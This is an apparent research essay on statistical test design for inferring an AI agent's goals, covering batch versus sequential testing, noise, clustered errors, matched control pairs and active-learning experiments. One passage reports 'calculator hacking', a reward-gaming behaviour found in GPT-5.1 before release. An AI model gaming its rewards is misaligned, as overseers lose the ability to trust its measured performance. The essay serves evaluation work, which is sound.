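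A similar inconsistency can still arise if the evaluator asks a language model to predict the agent's behavior under each hypothesis. Given a description such as "wants its grader's approval", the model may predict the behavior of a different agent in each scenario, and the table would then show the wrong correlations between outcomes. Writing the hypotheses precisely enough to determine the predictions reduces this risk.

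Filling in the table is the harder part of the evaluator's task. A classifier supplies a probability for every label of every image, while an evaluator has to work out or estimate how often an agent with a given goal would show each behavior. None of the guarantees covers errors in these probabilities. If T2 actually misled the evaluator in 30% of rollouts instead of the assumed 10%, the batch of T1 and T2 would give 0.83 bits, and the redundant pair T1 and T1′ would have been the better choice, with 0.88 bits.

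## What is lost by testing in parallel instead of one test at a time

Greedy joint selection avoids redundant tests within a batch, but it still fixes every test before any result is in. An evaluator who runs one test at a time can skip tests that earlier results have made irrelevant. The adaptivity gap is how much worse tests do when they are all chosen in advance than when each is chosen using the results so far. Depending on the candidate tests, there can be no gap or a gap of a factor of a hundred.

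### A tree of 1,024 hypotheses

Some questions about an agent's goal matter only after a particular answer to an earlier one. In CoinRun, the question of whether the agent wants the wall or just moves right matters only if the agent doesn't want the coin. Suppose a tree of such questions, ten levels deep, separates 1,024 equally likely goal hypotheses, and each fork splits the hypotheses below it in half. The pool has one noise-free test for each fork, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests. A fork's test gives 1 if the true hypothesis is on the right-hand branch below that fork, and 0 otherwise. It therefore separates the two branches below its own fork and gives 0 for every hypothesis elsewhere in the tree.

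An evaluator who tests one at a time starts at the top, follows the results down and identifies the hypothesis in 10 tests. A single batch has to contain all 1,023 tests. Every fork has two hypotheses below it whose paths split there, one going left and the other right, and then go left at every later fork. Tests above the fork give the same result for both hypotheses because their paths are the same up to that point. Tests below the fork or elsewhere in the tree give 0 for both. Only the fork's own test separates them, so the batch must include it.

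A batch must still be large even if the evaluator accepts less than certainty. Each test in a batch splits exactly one group of hypotheses in two, so s tests produce s + 1 groups, and the evaluator's best guess is right with probability (s + 1)/1,024. A 50% chance of naming the right hypothesis therefore takes 511 tests. Ten tests run in sequence give the full 10 bits of information, while a batch of ten gives at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits.

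A second round removes most of this loss. The first round uses the 31 tests for the top five levels, which leaves 32 hypotheses. The second uses the 31 tests that divide those, for a total of 62. Five rounds of two levels each take 3 tests per round, or 15 in all. These totals are the lowest possible for two and five rounds. Rounds of s₁, …, s_r tests can tell apart at most (s₁ + 1) × … × (s_r + 1) hypotheses, and for a product of 1,024 the total number of tests is smallest when the factors are equal.

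The same numbers apply to a more ordinary problem. Suppose an agent leaves its path for a coin only if the detour is short enough, and the evaluator wants to find the limit on detour length on a scale of 1,024 steps. Each test offers a coin at one distance. Testing in sequence and halving the remaining range each time takes 10 tests, while a single batch needs a test at each of the 1,023 boundaries between steps. In this case, though, a rough answer is often enough. Locating the limit within a tenth of the scale takes nine tests in one batch and at most four in sequence.

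### How large the gap can be

A batch of k noise-free yes/no tests has at most 2ᵏ combinations of outcomes, so identifying one of M hypotheses with certainty takes at least log₂ M tests. If the full pool of tests can tell every pair of hypotheses apart, some batch of at most M − 1 tests can too, which is a form of Bondy's theorem (1972). The evaluator can build such a batch by repeatedly adding any test that separates two hypotheses the batch can't yet tell apart. Each added test splits at least one group of indistinguishable hypotheses, so after at most M − 1 additions every hypothesis is in its own group.

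The tree is at the top of this range. A pool is at the bottom if it contains, for the same 1,024 hypotheses, ten tests that each reveal one binary digit of the hypothesis's number. These ten tests identify the hypothesis in a single batch, and testing in sequence would take just as many. The gap therefore depends on the pool as well as the hypotheses, and an evaluator who can write new scenarios can reduce it by designing tests that stay informative whatever the other results are. In CoinRun, for example, a level could have a coin behind the starting point and a permeable wall at the far end. A coin-seeker would turn back, a wall-seeker would stop at the wall, and an agent that moves right would go through it, so one test would separate all three hypotheses.

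Batch and sequential testing differ little in the number of tests they require when there are few hypotheses. Separating four hypotheses takes at most three tests in a batch and at least two in sequence. Separating twelve equally likely hypotheses takes at most 11 tests in a batch and an average of at least 3.6 in sequence, so batching requires at most about three times as many tests.

The loss also seems much smaller on typical problems than on the tree. Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes*, identified hypotheses in synthetic data and in a real data set on toxic chemicals, where some tests had random outcomes under some hypotheses. Testing in a fixed order typically needed at most 50% more tests than the theoretical minimum, and adaptive testing at most 20% more. These figures understate the loss from testing in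 a real batch, because a fixed order still lets the evaluator stop as soon as the answer is certain and a batch does not.

### Putting a price on rounds

How many rounds to run depends on what a round costs. Let each rollout cost 1 and each round cost an additional W, which covers waiting, scoring the results and choosing the next tests. If rollouts cost a dollar each and the evaluator would pay $100 to avoid a day's wait, then W = 100. For the tree, dividing the levels as evenly as possible between rounds gives these totals:

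| Rounds | Tests | Total cost if W = 20 | Total cost if W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,043 | 1,123 |
| 2 | 62 | 102 | 262 |
| 3 | 29 | 89 | 329 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 420 |
| 5 | 15 | 115 | 515 |
| 10 | 10 | 210 | 1,010 |

Three rounds are best for any W between 9 and 33, such as W = 20, and two are best for any W between 33 and 961, such as W = 100. A single batch is best only if a round counts as more than 961 rollouts.

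Yang and Carbonell analyzed the same trade-off for labels in *Buy-in-Bulk Active Learning* (2013). In their model, a batch of x labels costs axᵖ + b, where b is a set-up cost and p is at most 1. Setting a = 1, p = 1 and b = W gives the model above. One of their examples is a patient who may get worse while doctors run tests one after another, so the delay has to be weighed against extra tests.

Their learner keeps every classifier that agrees with the labels so far. It fills each batch with examples on which those classifiers disagree, then discards the ones that the new labels contradict. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the number of labels sufficient for an error rate of ε in k batches is at most of order

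k × ε^(−1/k) × θ^(1−1/k) × (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here d measures how rich the class of classifiers is, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and θ is small when the examples that the surviving classifiers disagree on quickly become rare as those classifiers improve. The factor ε^(−1/k) has the same form as the tree's 1,024^(1/r). If θ stays bounded, a second batch lowers the bound by a factor proportional to 1/√ε, which is on the order of ten for an error rate of 1%. With log(1/ε) batches, ε^(−1/k) is a constant, and the bound nearly matches the known bound for labeling one example at a time. These are upper bounds for a learner that doesn't check its batches for redundancy, so a learner that does may need fewer labels.

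Yang and Carbonell also give a method that sets batch sizes from the cost function. Each new batch costs at least twice as much as the one before until the region of disagreement has halved, and then the batches start small again. With a fixed charge W per round, the total cost is at most of order (m + W) log(1/ε), where m is roughly the number of labels it takes to halve the disagreement. Buying the labels one at a time would incur W for every label.

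### Diminishing returns after each result

Most of the general theorems about testing in rounds assume adaptive submodularity, a stricter form of diminishing returns in which the expected gain from a test never rises as results come in, whatever those results are. Ordinary submodularity only compares gains before any results are in. Golovin and Krause introduced the adaptive condition in *Adaptive Submodularity*. They proved that if it holds and gains are never negative, choosing the best next test each time achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the value of the best sequential plan. They also proved that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, problems without the property can be extremely hard to approximate.

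Information gain does not have this property in general, as the tree shows. Before any results, the test for a fork at the lowest level is expected to give 0.011 bits, because its outcome is almost certainly 0. After nine results that lead to that fork, the same test is expected to give a full bit. Its expected information averaged over all possible earlier results still falls, as ordinary submodularity requires, because most of those results make the test uninformative.

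A different score, the total probability of the hypotheses that the results rule out, is adaptive submodular for noise-free tests. By this score, the lowest-level test has an expected gain of 0.0020 at the start and 0.0010 after the nine favorable results. But the score requires tests that can rule out a hypothesis completely, and a test that misleads in 5% of rollouts never does. For decisions, *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information* (Chen, Javdani and Karbasi, 2015) replaced the value of information with a related score that is adaptive submodular, and applied it to problems such as locating objects by touch with a robot. An evaluator who scores batches by joint information can't assume that the theorems below about adaptive submodularity apply.

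### How many rounds are enough

Chen and Krause (2013) proved in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization* that, for adaptive submodular problems, greedily chosen batches are competitive with the best batch plan. They also found that in some cases batches needed only slightly more tests than fully sequential testing. The first result is the general one, but it doesn't measure how much either plan loses by batching. Tang and Yuan (2021) point out in *Partial-Adaptive Submodular Maximization* that the guarantee can become arbitrarily bad when batches are compared with fully sequential testing.

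*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) compares batches with sequential testing. Suppose an evaluator can run k of n candidate tests. If the score is adaptive submodular and gains are never negative, on the order of log n × log k rounds are enough to achieve 1 − 1/e − ε of the value of the best sequential plan, which is almost the same guarantee as greedy sequential testing.

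Their method lets batch sizes vary. While building a batch, the evaluator calculates the largest expected gain from adding a test now and the average gain from choosing the best next test after seeing the pending results. When the first falls below (1 − ε) times the second, the evaluator stops adding tests and runs the batch. In the tree, scored by excluded probability, the ratio of the first to the second falls to one half as soon as the batch contains the top test, because either second-level test has a 50% chance of being useless. The evaluator therefore runs the tree's tests one at a time for any ε below one half.

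The theorem describes how the number of rounds grows and gives little guidance for small budgets. With 1,000 candidates and ten tests, ln n × ln k is about 16, more than the ten rounds that fully sequential testing takes. The constants in the proof are also large, and for ε = 0.1 they multiply this product by about 380. The method may stop after far fewer rounds in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

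Esfandiari and colleagues also proved that fewer than order log n rounds can't guarantee any constant fraction of the best sequential value. In their example, items are hidden in bags, each twice the size of the one before, and the score is the number of different bags chosen from. Choosing an item reveals everything else in its bag. With 1,023 items in ten bags, an evaluator choosing one at a time can pick from a new bag each time and reach all ten. A batch of ten reaches only about 3.7 bags on average, because most of its items come from the largest bags. The example also shows that batches of a fixed size r can lose a factor of order r/log² r compared with sequential testing, which grows without limit as r increases.

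Tang and Yuan's rule is simpler to calculate. It compares the total gain of the k best remaining candidates with the same total at the start of the batch, and closes the batch when the ratio falls below a chosen α. Under the same two conditions, the rule achieves at least 1 − e^(−α) of the best sequential value. With α = 1, testing is fully sequential and the guarantee is 63%. The guarantee falls to 39% at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 0, where all the tests go in one batch.

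Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, proved the result closest to an evaluator's problem, and it doesn't require adaptive submodularity. When each of M hypotheses fully determines every outcome, identifying the right one in r rounds takes at most about M^(1/r) times as many tests as the best sequential plan, apart from logarithmic factors, and some problems require nearly that many. The tree follows the same pattern. In experiments with about 400 hypotheses from real data and 10,000 synthetic ones, about six rounds did as well as fully sequential testing. Their rounds fix the order of the tests but let the evaluator stop partway through, so an evaluator who has to run whole batches should expect to use more tests.

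Adding a second round of tests can make an especially large difference. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna, 2018) describes a problem with n questions in which a first test settles all but one, and a second test settles the last. An evaluator who chooses every test in advance doesn't know which question will be left, so they must prepare for nearly all of them, which takes on the order of n tests. The paper also proves that, for this type of problem, testing in r rounds can require at least on the order of n^(1/r)/r³ times as many tests as the best sequential strategy.

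For some problems, then, one batch is far worse than two or three rounds. The loss is limited if outcomes are independent, the score is submodular and the evaluator wants the highest score within a fixed limit on testing, rather than the least testing needed to reach a target. Ghuge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for a broad class of limits on which tests can be run, choosing in advance then loses at most a factor of two in value. But tests of an agent's goal are useful because their outcomes all depend on the same unknown goal, so results are usually correlated and the bound doesn't apply. In the tree, choosing ten tests in advance already loses a factor of almost three in bits.

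### Corrected bounds on the number of tests

Other theorems fix a target, such as certainty about the hypothesis, and bound the number of tests needed to reach it. Older papers often quote an incorrect version. Golovin and Krause originally claimed that greedy sequential testing takes at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times as many tests as the best plan, where Q is the target score and η is the smallest possible shortfall. Nan and Saligrama (2017) found an error in the proof in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*. Golovin and Krause then published a new proof with a squared logarithm, under stronger conditions. Jia and colleagues note that the error had also spread to work on noisy hypothesis testing.

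Esfandiari and colleagues restored a bound with a single logarithm, but it also grows with the number of candidate tests. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, removed that dependence and proved a factor of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) for a slightly narrower class of scores. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) lists this as the most recent general guarantee.

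For the tree, Q/η is 1,023 if the score is excluded probability. The original claim would have guaranteed at most 79 tests. The bound from Esfandiari and colleagues is 153, and the newest, from Al-Thani and colleagues, is 317. The newest is the weakest here because its advantage appears only when the pool is much larger or tests differ greatly in cost. Greedy testing takes 10 tests, so none of these bounds predicts the number well.

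### Sorting items into groups

For one problem, researchers know almost exactly how the number of tests needed depends on the number of rounds. In *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities*, Black, Mazumdar and Saha (2025) study how to sort n items into at most k unknown groups by asking whether two items are in the same group. An evaluator would face this problem when grouping near-duplicate scenarios by asking a reviewer to compare two at a time.

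A single batch has to ask about every pair, even with only three groups. Suppose it omits the pair x and y, and all the other items form one group. If the answers show that x and y are both outside that group, they may form a second group together or be alone in two separate groups, and no other question can settle which. Fully sequential questioning takes a number of questions of order nk. With a constant number of rounds r, the number needed is of order

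n^(1 + 1/(2^r − 1)) × k^(1 − 1/(2^r − 1)).

Ignoring constant factors, for 1,000 items in ten groups this is 1,000,000 questions for one round, about 46,000 for two, 19,000 for three and 14,000 for four, compared with 10,000 for sequential questioning. The exponent falls much faster than the tree's 1/r, and on the order of log log n rounds are enough to match sequential questioning, whereas the best earlier method needed k − 1. The lower bound covers only deterministic methods, so a randomized one might do better, and all these results assume correct answers.

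More informative questions can partly replace extra rounds. If a reviewer looks at s items together (for s up to √n) and reports how many groups they belong to, a single batch needs only about n²/s² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### When results don't affect the choice

In some models, batching loses nothing. Suppose that the outcome of a test is a number, such as the length of an agent's detour, and equals xᵀw plus noise. The vector x describes the test, and w contains the unknown weights in the agent's goal. If w has a normal prior with covariance V and the noise is normal with known variance σ², the information score of the test is

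½ log₂(1 + xᵀVx/σ²),

and running it changes the covariance to

V − Vx xᵀV/(σ² + xᵀVx).

Neither formula includes the test's outcome. The outcome changes the evaluator's best estimate of w, but not the remaining uncertainty or the value of any later test. With a single weight of variance 1, noise of variance 1 and x = 1, the first test gives 0.5 bits and repeating it gives 0.29, whatever the first result was. An evaluator can therefore work out the best sequence in advance, including how many tests are needed to reach a given precision, and run them all at once. BayesAME, a method for choosing benchmark items for language models, is an example of the Gaussian case.

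The result depends on the evaluator knowing the prior covariance and the noise variance. If the evaluator has to estimate the noise from the same rollouts, results that vary more than expected can change which test is best. The result also fails when the agent chooses between two options and the evaluator records only the choice. Such a test is usually most informative when the agent is nearly indifferent, and the evaluator needs the agent's earlier choices to find that point, as in the search for the longest detour an agent will make.

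## When near-duplicate tests are worth running

A second test of the same distinction can be useful because an agent's behavior varies from rollout to rollout, and the first result may be misleading. T1′ can therefore be a better addition to T1 than a very noisy test of a new distinction.

### Repeats and noise

The value of repeating a test depends on how noisy the test is. Suppose a test splits the hypotheses into two equally likely halves and points to the wrong half at a fixed rate, independently in each rollout.

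| Misleading results | First rollout | Second rollout adds | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.714 bits | 0.167 bits | 23% |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits | 40% |
| 20% | 0.278 bits | 0.182 bits | 66% |
| 30% | 0.119 bits | 0.100 bits | 84% |

If the only available test of some distinction gives the right answer in 70% of rollouts, a majority vote over 15 rollouts is right 95% of the time. A rule that forbids similar tests would allow only one rollout. Greedy joint selection needs no extra rule to choose between repeating a test and testing a new distinction, because the gain it computes for each test already accounts for that test's noise.

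Tests of language models are often this noisy. *FIGS* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), ran 100 scenarios three times with each of three assistants. Depending on the assistant, only 49–62% of the scenarios received the same pass/fail verdict all three times. If every scenario were equally unstable, 15–22% of rollouts would give the less common verdict.

But some tests give less stable results than others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Repeats were informative only for those 16, so an evaluator with several rounds could use the early rounds to find which tests vary.

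Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it samples its output, is not a good substitute for repeats. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 agent rollouts, still found measurable variation at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that a lower temperature changes the behavior under study. Suppose an agent chooses an action 95% of the time under one goal and 60% of the time under another. At the normal temperature, a rollout gives 0.14 bits of information about which goal the agent has. If temperature 0 makes the agent always take its most likely action, both goals produce the same choice and the test gives no information about the goal.

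### Errors that tests share

The 0.167 bits for T1′ depend on the two tests misleading independently. If both levels have the same layout, and there is a 5% chance that this layout misleads the agent every time, the two outcomes always agree. T1′ then adds nothing, and the pair gives 0.714 bits, but the independence formula still gives 0.880.

The same mistake makes the evaluator overconfident. After two matching results, the formula assigns 99.7% probability to the half they point to, but the correct figure is 95%. After ten matching results, the calculated odds are about six trillion to one, while the correct odds are still 19 to 1.

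Part of the error usually comes from the scenario and part from the rollout. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a given wording reverses the agent's usual choice, and each rollout has a separate 10% chance of departing from what the agent usually does with that wording. A single rollout then gives the wrong answer 18% of the time. The table is calculated as if each wording's chance of reversing the choice were independent of the others.

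| Plan | Joint information |
|---|---|
| One wording, one rollout | 0.32 bits |
| One wording, two rollouts | 0.41 bits |
| Two wordings, one rollout each | 0.52 bits |
| One wording, unlimited rollouts | 0.53 bits |
| Three wordings, one rollout each | 0.65 bits |

Two wordings of a scenario, each run once, give almost as much information as unlimited rollouts of one wording, and three wordings give more. Rewording a scenario reduces both the rollout error and the error from the particular wording, as long as the new version still tests the same distinction, while rerunning it reduces only the rollout error.

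Wording effects can be large. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answered correctly. The experiment ran each version only once, so some of that variance may be rollout noise, and Romanou and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound. The figure also covers only correctness, and wording may affect goal-directed behavior more or less strongly.

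Benchmark studies seem to disagree about whether repeats are worthwhile. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, with a fixed number of model calls. Asking every question three times added hardly any information, and the error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as when the calls were used for new questions and then for new wordings. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers can make comparisons between two models much more sensitive.

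The difference lies in what each study estimated. A single model's average score depends heavily on which questions are in the set, and repeating those questions can't reduce the error this causes. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and Wang found that most of the remaining noise typically came from the rollouts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction for agents. With more runs, an evaluator can measure performance on a fixed set of tasks as precisely as they like, but can't correct for an unrepresentative set.

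Statisticians allow for shared errors by grouping related observations into clusters. Miller applied this method to DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large as treating them as independent, so they gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. For another reading benchmark, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10.

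A standard formula, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, gives the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average:

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the average number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If an evaluator runs ten versions of each of ten scenarios and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the 100 rollouts are worth about 27 independent ones. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles clusters by resampling each one as a whole. But these corrections need many clusters, with about 50 as the usual minimum according to *GYROval*, and an evaluator may have only ten families of scenarios. For small evaluations, *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

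An entire batch can share an error if one model judges all the transcripts. When Messing had three judge models score 141 responses for safety, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall estimate. Using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt reduced the standard error by 49% compared with one of each. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times reduced it by only another 5%, at more than ten times the cost.

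Joint information can account for shared errors if the evaluator adds them to the table of predictions. Each column then pairs a hypothesis with a possible layout effect, and the evaluator calculates the information about the hypothesis alone. This gives the correct 0.714 bits for T1 and T1′ when they always fail together. But diminishing returns are no longer guaranteed, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes for correlated noise. *A brief note on submodular optimization* gives an example in which one sensor increases the gain from another because their errors are correlated.

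### Matched pairs

Some tests are informative only in combination. Suppose an agent wants either coins or gems. It uses a red lever for one and a blue lever for the other, but the evaluator doesn't know which lever is for which. In the free-choice test, the agent pulls one lever and keeps what it gets. In the control, it needs a coin to open the only exit, so it pulls its coin lever whatever its goal.

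| Goal | Lever it uses for coins | Free choice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Red | Red | Red |
| Coins | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Gems | Red | Blue | Red |
| Gems | Blue | Red | Blue |

If all four rows are equally likely, agents with either goal pull each lever half the time in both tests, so each test alone gives 0 bits about the goal. An agent that pulls the same lever twice wants coins and one that switches wants gems, so the two tests together give 1 bit, and their redundancy is −1 bit.

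Top-k selection ranks both tests at the bottom. Greedy joint selection misses them too, because it adds one test at a time and neither has any gain on its own. It instead chooses a test that misleads in 40% of rollouts and gives 0.029 bits. Two rollouts of that test give 0.057 bits, or 6% of what the matched pair gives, so the 75% guarantee for batches of two no longer holds. A diversity penalty can only make the pair less likely to be chosen, because it lowers scores for similarity and the two scenarios may be nearly identical.

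The guarantee fails because information about the goal alone is not submodular here. The free-choice test adds no information to an empty batch but adds a full bit to a batch that contains the control. The two-coin example from Krause and Guestrin has the same structure. The outcomes are independent given both the goal and the habit, but given only the goal, they still depend on each other through the habit.

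The problem is less severe when the evaluator has some idea of the habit. If the agent is 80% likely to use red for coins, the free-choice test gives 0.278 bits on its own, and the control then adds 0.722 bits. Greedy joint selection will select the control as long as the free-choice test scores well enough to enter the batch.

A more reliable remedy is to treat each scenario and its control as one candidate and compare candidates by gain per rollout. The lever pair gives 0.5 bits per rollout, far more than the test that misleads 40% of the time. A pool of 1,000 tests contains 499,500 pairs, but an evaluator who writes one control for each scenario only has to score each scenario with its own control. The table needs a column for every combination of goal and habit. If it had only one column per goal, every entry for the lever tests would be 0.5, and the independence formula would give the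 pair 2 − 2 = 0 bits even when scored as a unit. Scoring only pairs would miss combinations of three tests, such as a scenario that needs controls for two habits. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) gives guarantees for the more general approach of adding several items at each step.

Alternatively, the evaluator could score tests by the information they give about the goal and the habit together. Each lever test would then give 1 bit, and diminishing returns would hold again. But tests of habits unrelated to the goal would also score well. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) gives an example with a design setting between 0 and 1. The best setting is 1 for learning about the parameter of interest, but ½ for learning about all the unknown parameters.

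*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) shows how inefficient testing can become when a control is overlooked. Suppose its "treasure hunt" example, adapted from *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010), has 1,024 possible goals and one unknown habit. One test reveals the habit. Ten others each report one binary digit of the goal's number, but the habit determines whether that digit is reversed. There are also 1,024 slow tests, each checking for a single goal.

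The habit test and the ten digit tests identify the goal in 11 rollouts, even when run as a single batch. An evaluator who always picks the test that gives the most information about the goal runs only slow tests, about 512 of them on average. In a batch of 11, greedy joint selection would also choose only slow tests and get 0.12 bits of information about the goal instead of 10.

Chen and colleagues' method pairs up goal-habit combinations that have different goals, and scores a test by how many pairs it breaks up by ruling out at least one member. The lever example has four such pairs, and either lever test breaks up three, for 75% of the maximum score. The method discounts noisy tests, so a direct goal test that misleads 40% of the time gets only 11%. The evaluator would therefore choose the lever tests. The method's guarantee applies to two-outcome tests run one at a time, so it doesn't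 directly cover batches.

Matched pairs also make repeats more valuable, because an error in just one result reverses the conclusion. If each lever test misleads in 5% of rollouts, the pair misleads 9.5% of the time and gives 0.547 bits of information instead of 1. The control removes the uncertainty about the habit, and repeating both tests reduces the remaining noise.

### Goals missing from the list

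All of these scores assume that the true goal is on the evaluator's list. Suppose a CoinRun evaluator lists the coin, the wall and moving right, but the agent heads for the brighter side of the screen, which has always been the right side. A level with its coin and wall on the right and its bright side on the left would expose this goal. But all three listed hypotheses predict that the agent will go right, so the test has an information score of zero. An evaluator who relies on joint information has no reason to include it in any batch.

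More tests of the listed distinctions could make the evaluator nearly certain that the agent just moves right. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that some hypotheses fit better than others even when none is true, and *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) warns that the resulting beliefs can be unreliable or biased. The first paper and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) develop ways to choose experiments when the model is wrong, but the first paper deals with outliers and incorrect assumptions about noise, which are different problems from a missing goal.

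Choosing some tests at random is a simpler safeguard. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman ran 9,060 simulations in which artificial scientists chose experiments, formed theories and shared what they found. Scientists who chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. Those who looked for experiments on which their theories disagreed did worse, although their theories fit their own data better. Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) quotes Dubova calling this an "illusion of progress".

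The result doesn't show that a small random reserve is enough, because the simulated scientists who chose experiments by theory started with ten random observations, made 10% of their later choices at random, and still did worse. But they had to build theories from scratch, which is harder than choosing from a list of goals that may well contain the right one. So the simulations are better evidence that theory-driven testing can hide its own failures than that evaluators should choose every test at random.

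A study of deployed models supports random sampling more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They found that auditing such replies would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new way of gaming rewards in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. A random sample from the evaluator's own scenarios might have missed it, because people tend to write scenarios with particular hypotheses in mind.

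A random reserve sacrifices little information about the listed goals, because it replaces the last and least valuable tests in the batch. In the earlier pool with three versions of T1, which misleads in 5% of rollouts, and three of T2, which misleads in 10%, the sixth greedy choice adds only 0.077 of the batch's 1.820 bits. But a small reserve will probably miss an unlisted goal that few scenarios would reveal. If 10% of scenarios would reveal the goal, ten random tests have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% would, the chance is about 10%, and the evaluator would need 299 random tests to raise it to 95%.

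The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as a surprise. If every listed hypothesis predicts the same behavior in ten random tests, and each test has a 5% chance of giving a misleading result, three or more contrary results would occur only about 1.2% of the time. An evaluator who sees three should therefore suspect that the list is incomplete or that the predicted error rates are too low.

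## Experiments on choosing data to label

Researchers first measured the savings from batch-aware selection on labeling tasks. In these tasks, a candidate image or text corresponds to a test, its label to the outcome, and the possible weights of a neural network to the hypotheses. In a typical experiment, the researchers have every label but hide most of them. They train a network on a few labeled examples, use it to score the remaining examples, reveal the labels of one batch, retrain the network and repeat. They then compare selection rules by how many labels the network needs to reach a given accuracy on separate examples.

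### BatchBALD against top-k selection

Kirsch and colleagues compared BatchBALD, which scores the information in a batch jointly, with top-k selection, which scores each point separately and takes the k highest. They used image classifiers with dropout to represent uncertainty about the weights. The main comparisons used batches of 5 or 10, and they reported the median of six trials.

Their clearest test of redundancy used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put three copies of every training image in the pool and added slight noise so that no two copies were identical. Each method started with 20 labeled digits and added ten at a time. Top-k selection did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD still worked well. Top-k selection got steadily worse as they added more copies to the pool. An evaluator's pool of tests is similarly redundant if most of its scenarios are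 variations on a few templates.

The advantage was smaller without artificial copies. The table gives the median number of labels needed for ordinary MNIST and for CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs that is harder to classify.

| Images | Accuracy reached | Top-k selection | BatchBALD | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 120 | 90 | 25% |
| MNIST | 95% | 250 | 200 | 20% |
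| CINIC-10 | 59% | 1,330 | 1,170 | 12% |

The MNIST difference is unlikely to come from one lucky run. The middle half of the BatchBALD trials reached 95% accuracy with 190 to 230 labels, while the same range for top-k selection started at 250 and went past 300. But the network, its settings and the retraining procedure mattered at least as much as the selection method. By changing them, Kirsch and colleagues reduced the number of labels top-k selection needed for 95% accuracy from 335, in an earlier experiment, to 250. That saved 85 labels, compared with the 50 saved by switching to BatchBALD. On CINIC-10, where they fine-tuned a network already trained on other photographs, BatchBALD was ahead only after the first 500 labels.

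Redundancy also caused problems in a pool without deliberately added copies. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, top-k selection in batches of five did no better than random choice. BatchBALD did better than both, and it spread its labels more evenly over the classes, some of which top-k selection neglected.

On MNIST, top-k selection got much worse as batches grew from 1 to 40. BatchBALD did as well with batches of 10 as with batches of 5, and only slightly worse with batches of 40. Kirsch and colleagues thought the slight drop might be due to noise in their estimates of joint information. With batches of 10, BatchBALD did nearly as well as when choosing one image at a time, so the adaptivity gap was small in this experiment. Batches of 10 also took far less computing time overall, because the network needed retraining only a tenth as often.

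### Sampling in proportion to the score

The main challenge to BatchBALD came from a much simpler method. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, proposed drawing a batch at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, developed the idea and tested it more widely. In the version called power sampling, the probability of drawing candidate i is proportional to

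sᵢ^β,

where sᵢ is its individual score. The evaluator draws without replacement until the batch is full. With β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β increases the rule approaches top-k selection. PowerBALD is power sampling applied to information scores. Two variants use exp(βsᵢ) or the candidate's rank to the power −β in place of sᵢ^β. The rank version is meant for scores whose order is more reliable than their size.

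A program can draw the whole batch in one step by adding independent Gumbel noise with scale 1/β to the logarithm of each score and taking the k items with the highest totals. This takes one line of code and works with any positive score.

Near-duplicates tend to have nearly equal scores, so they sit together in the ranking, and top-k selection takes the whole group before any lower-ranked candidate. Random sampling reduces this duplication by taking only some of the group, which leaves room for lower-ranked candidates while still avoiding those with scores near zero.

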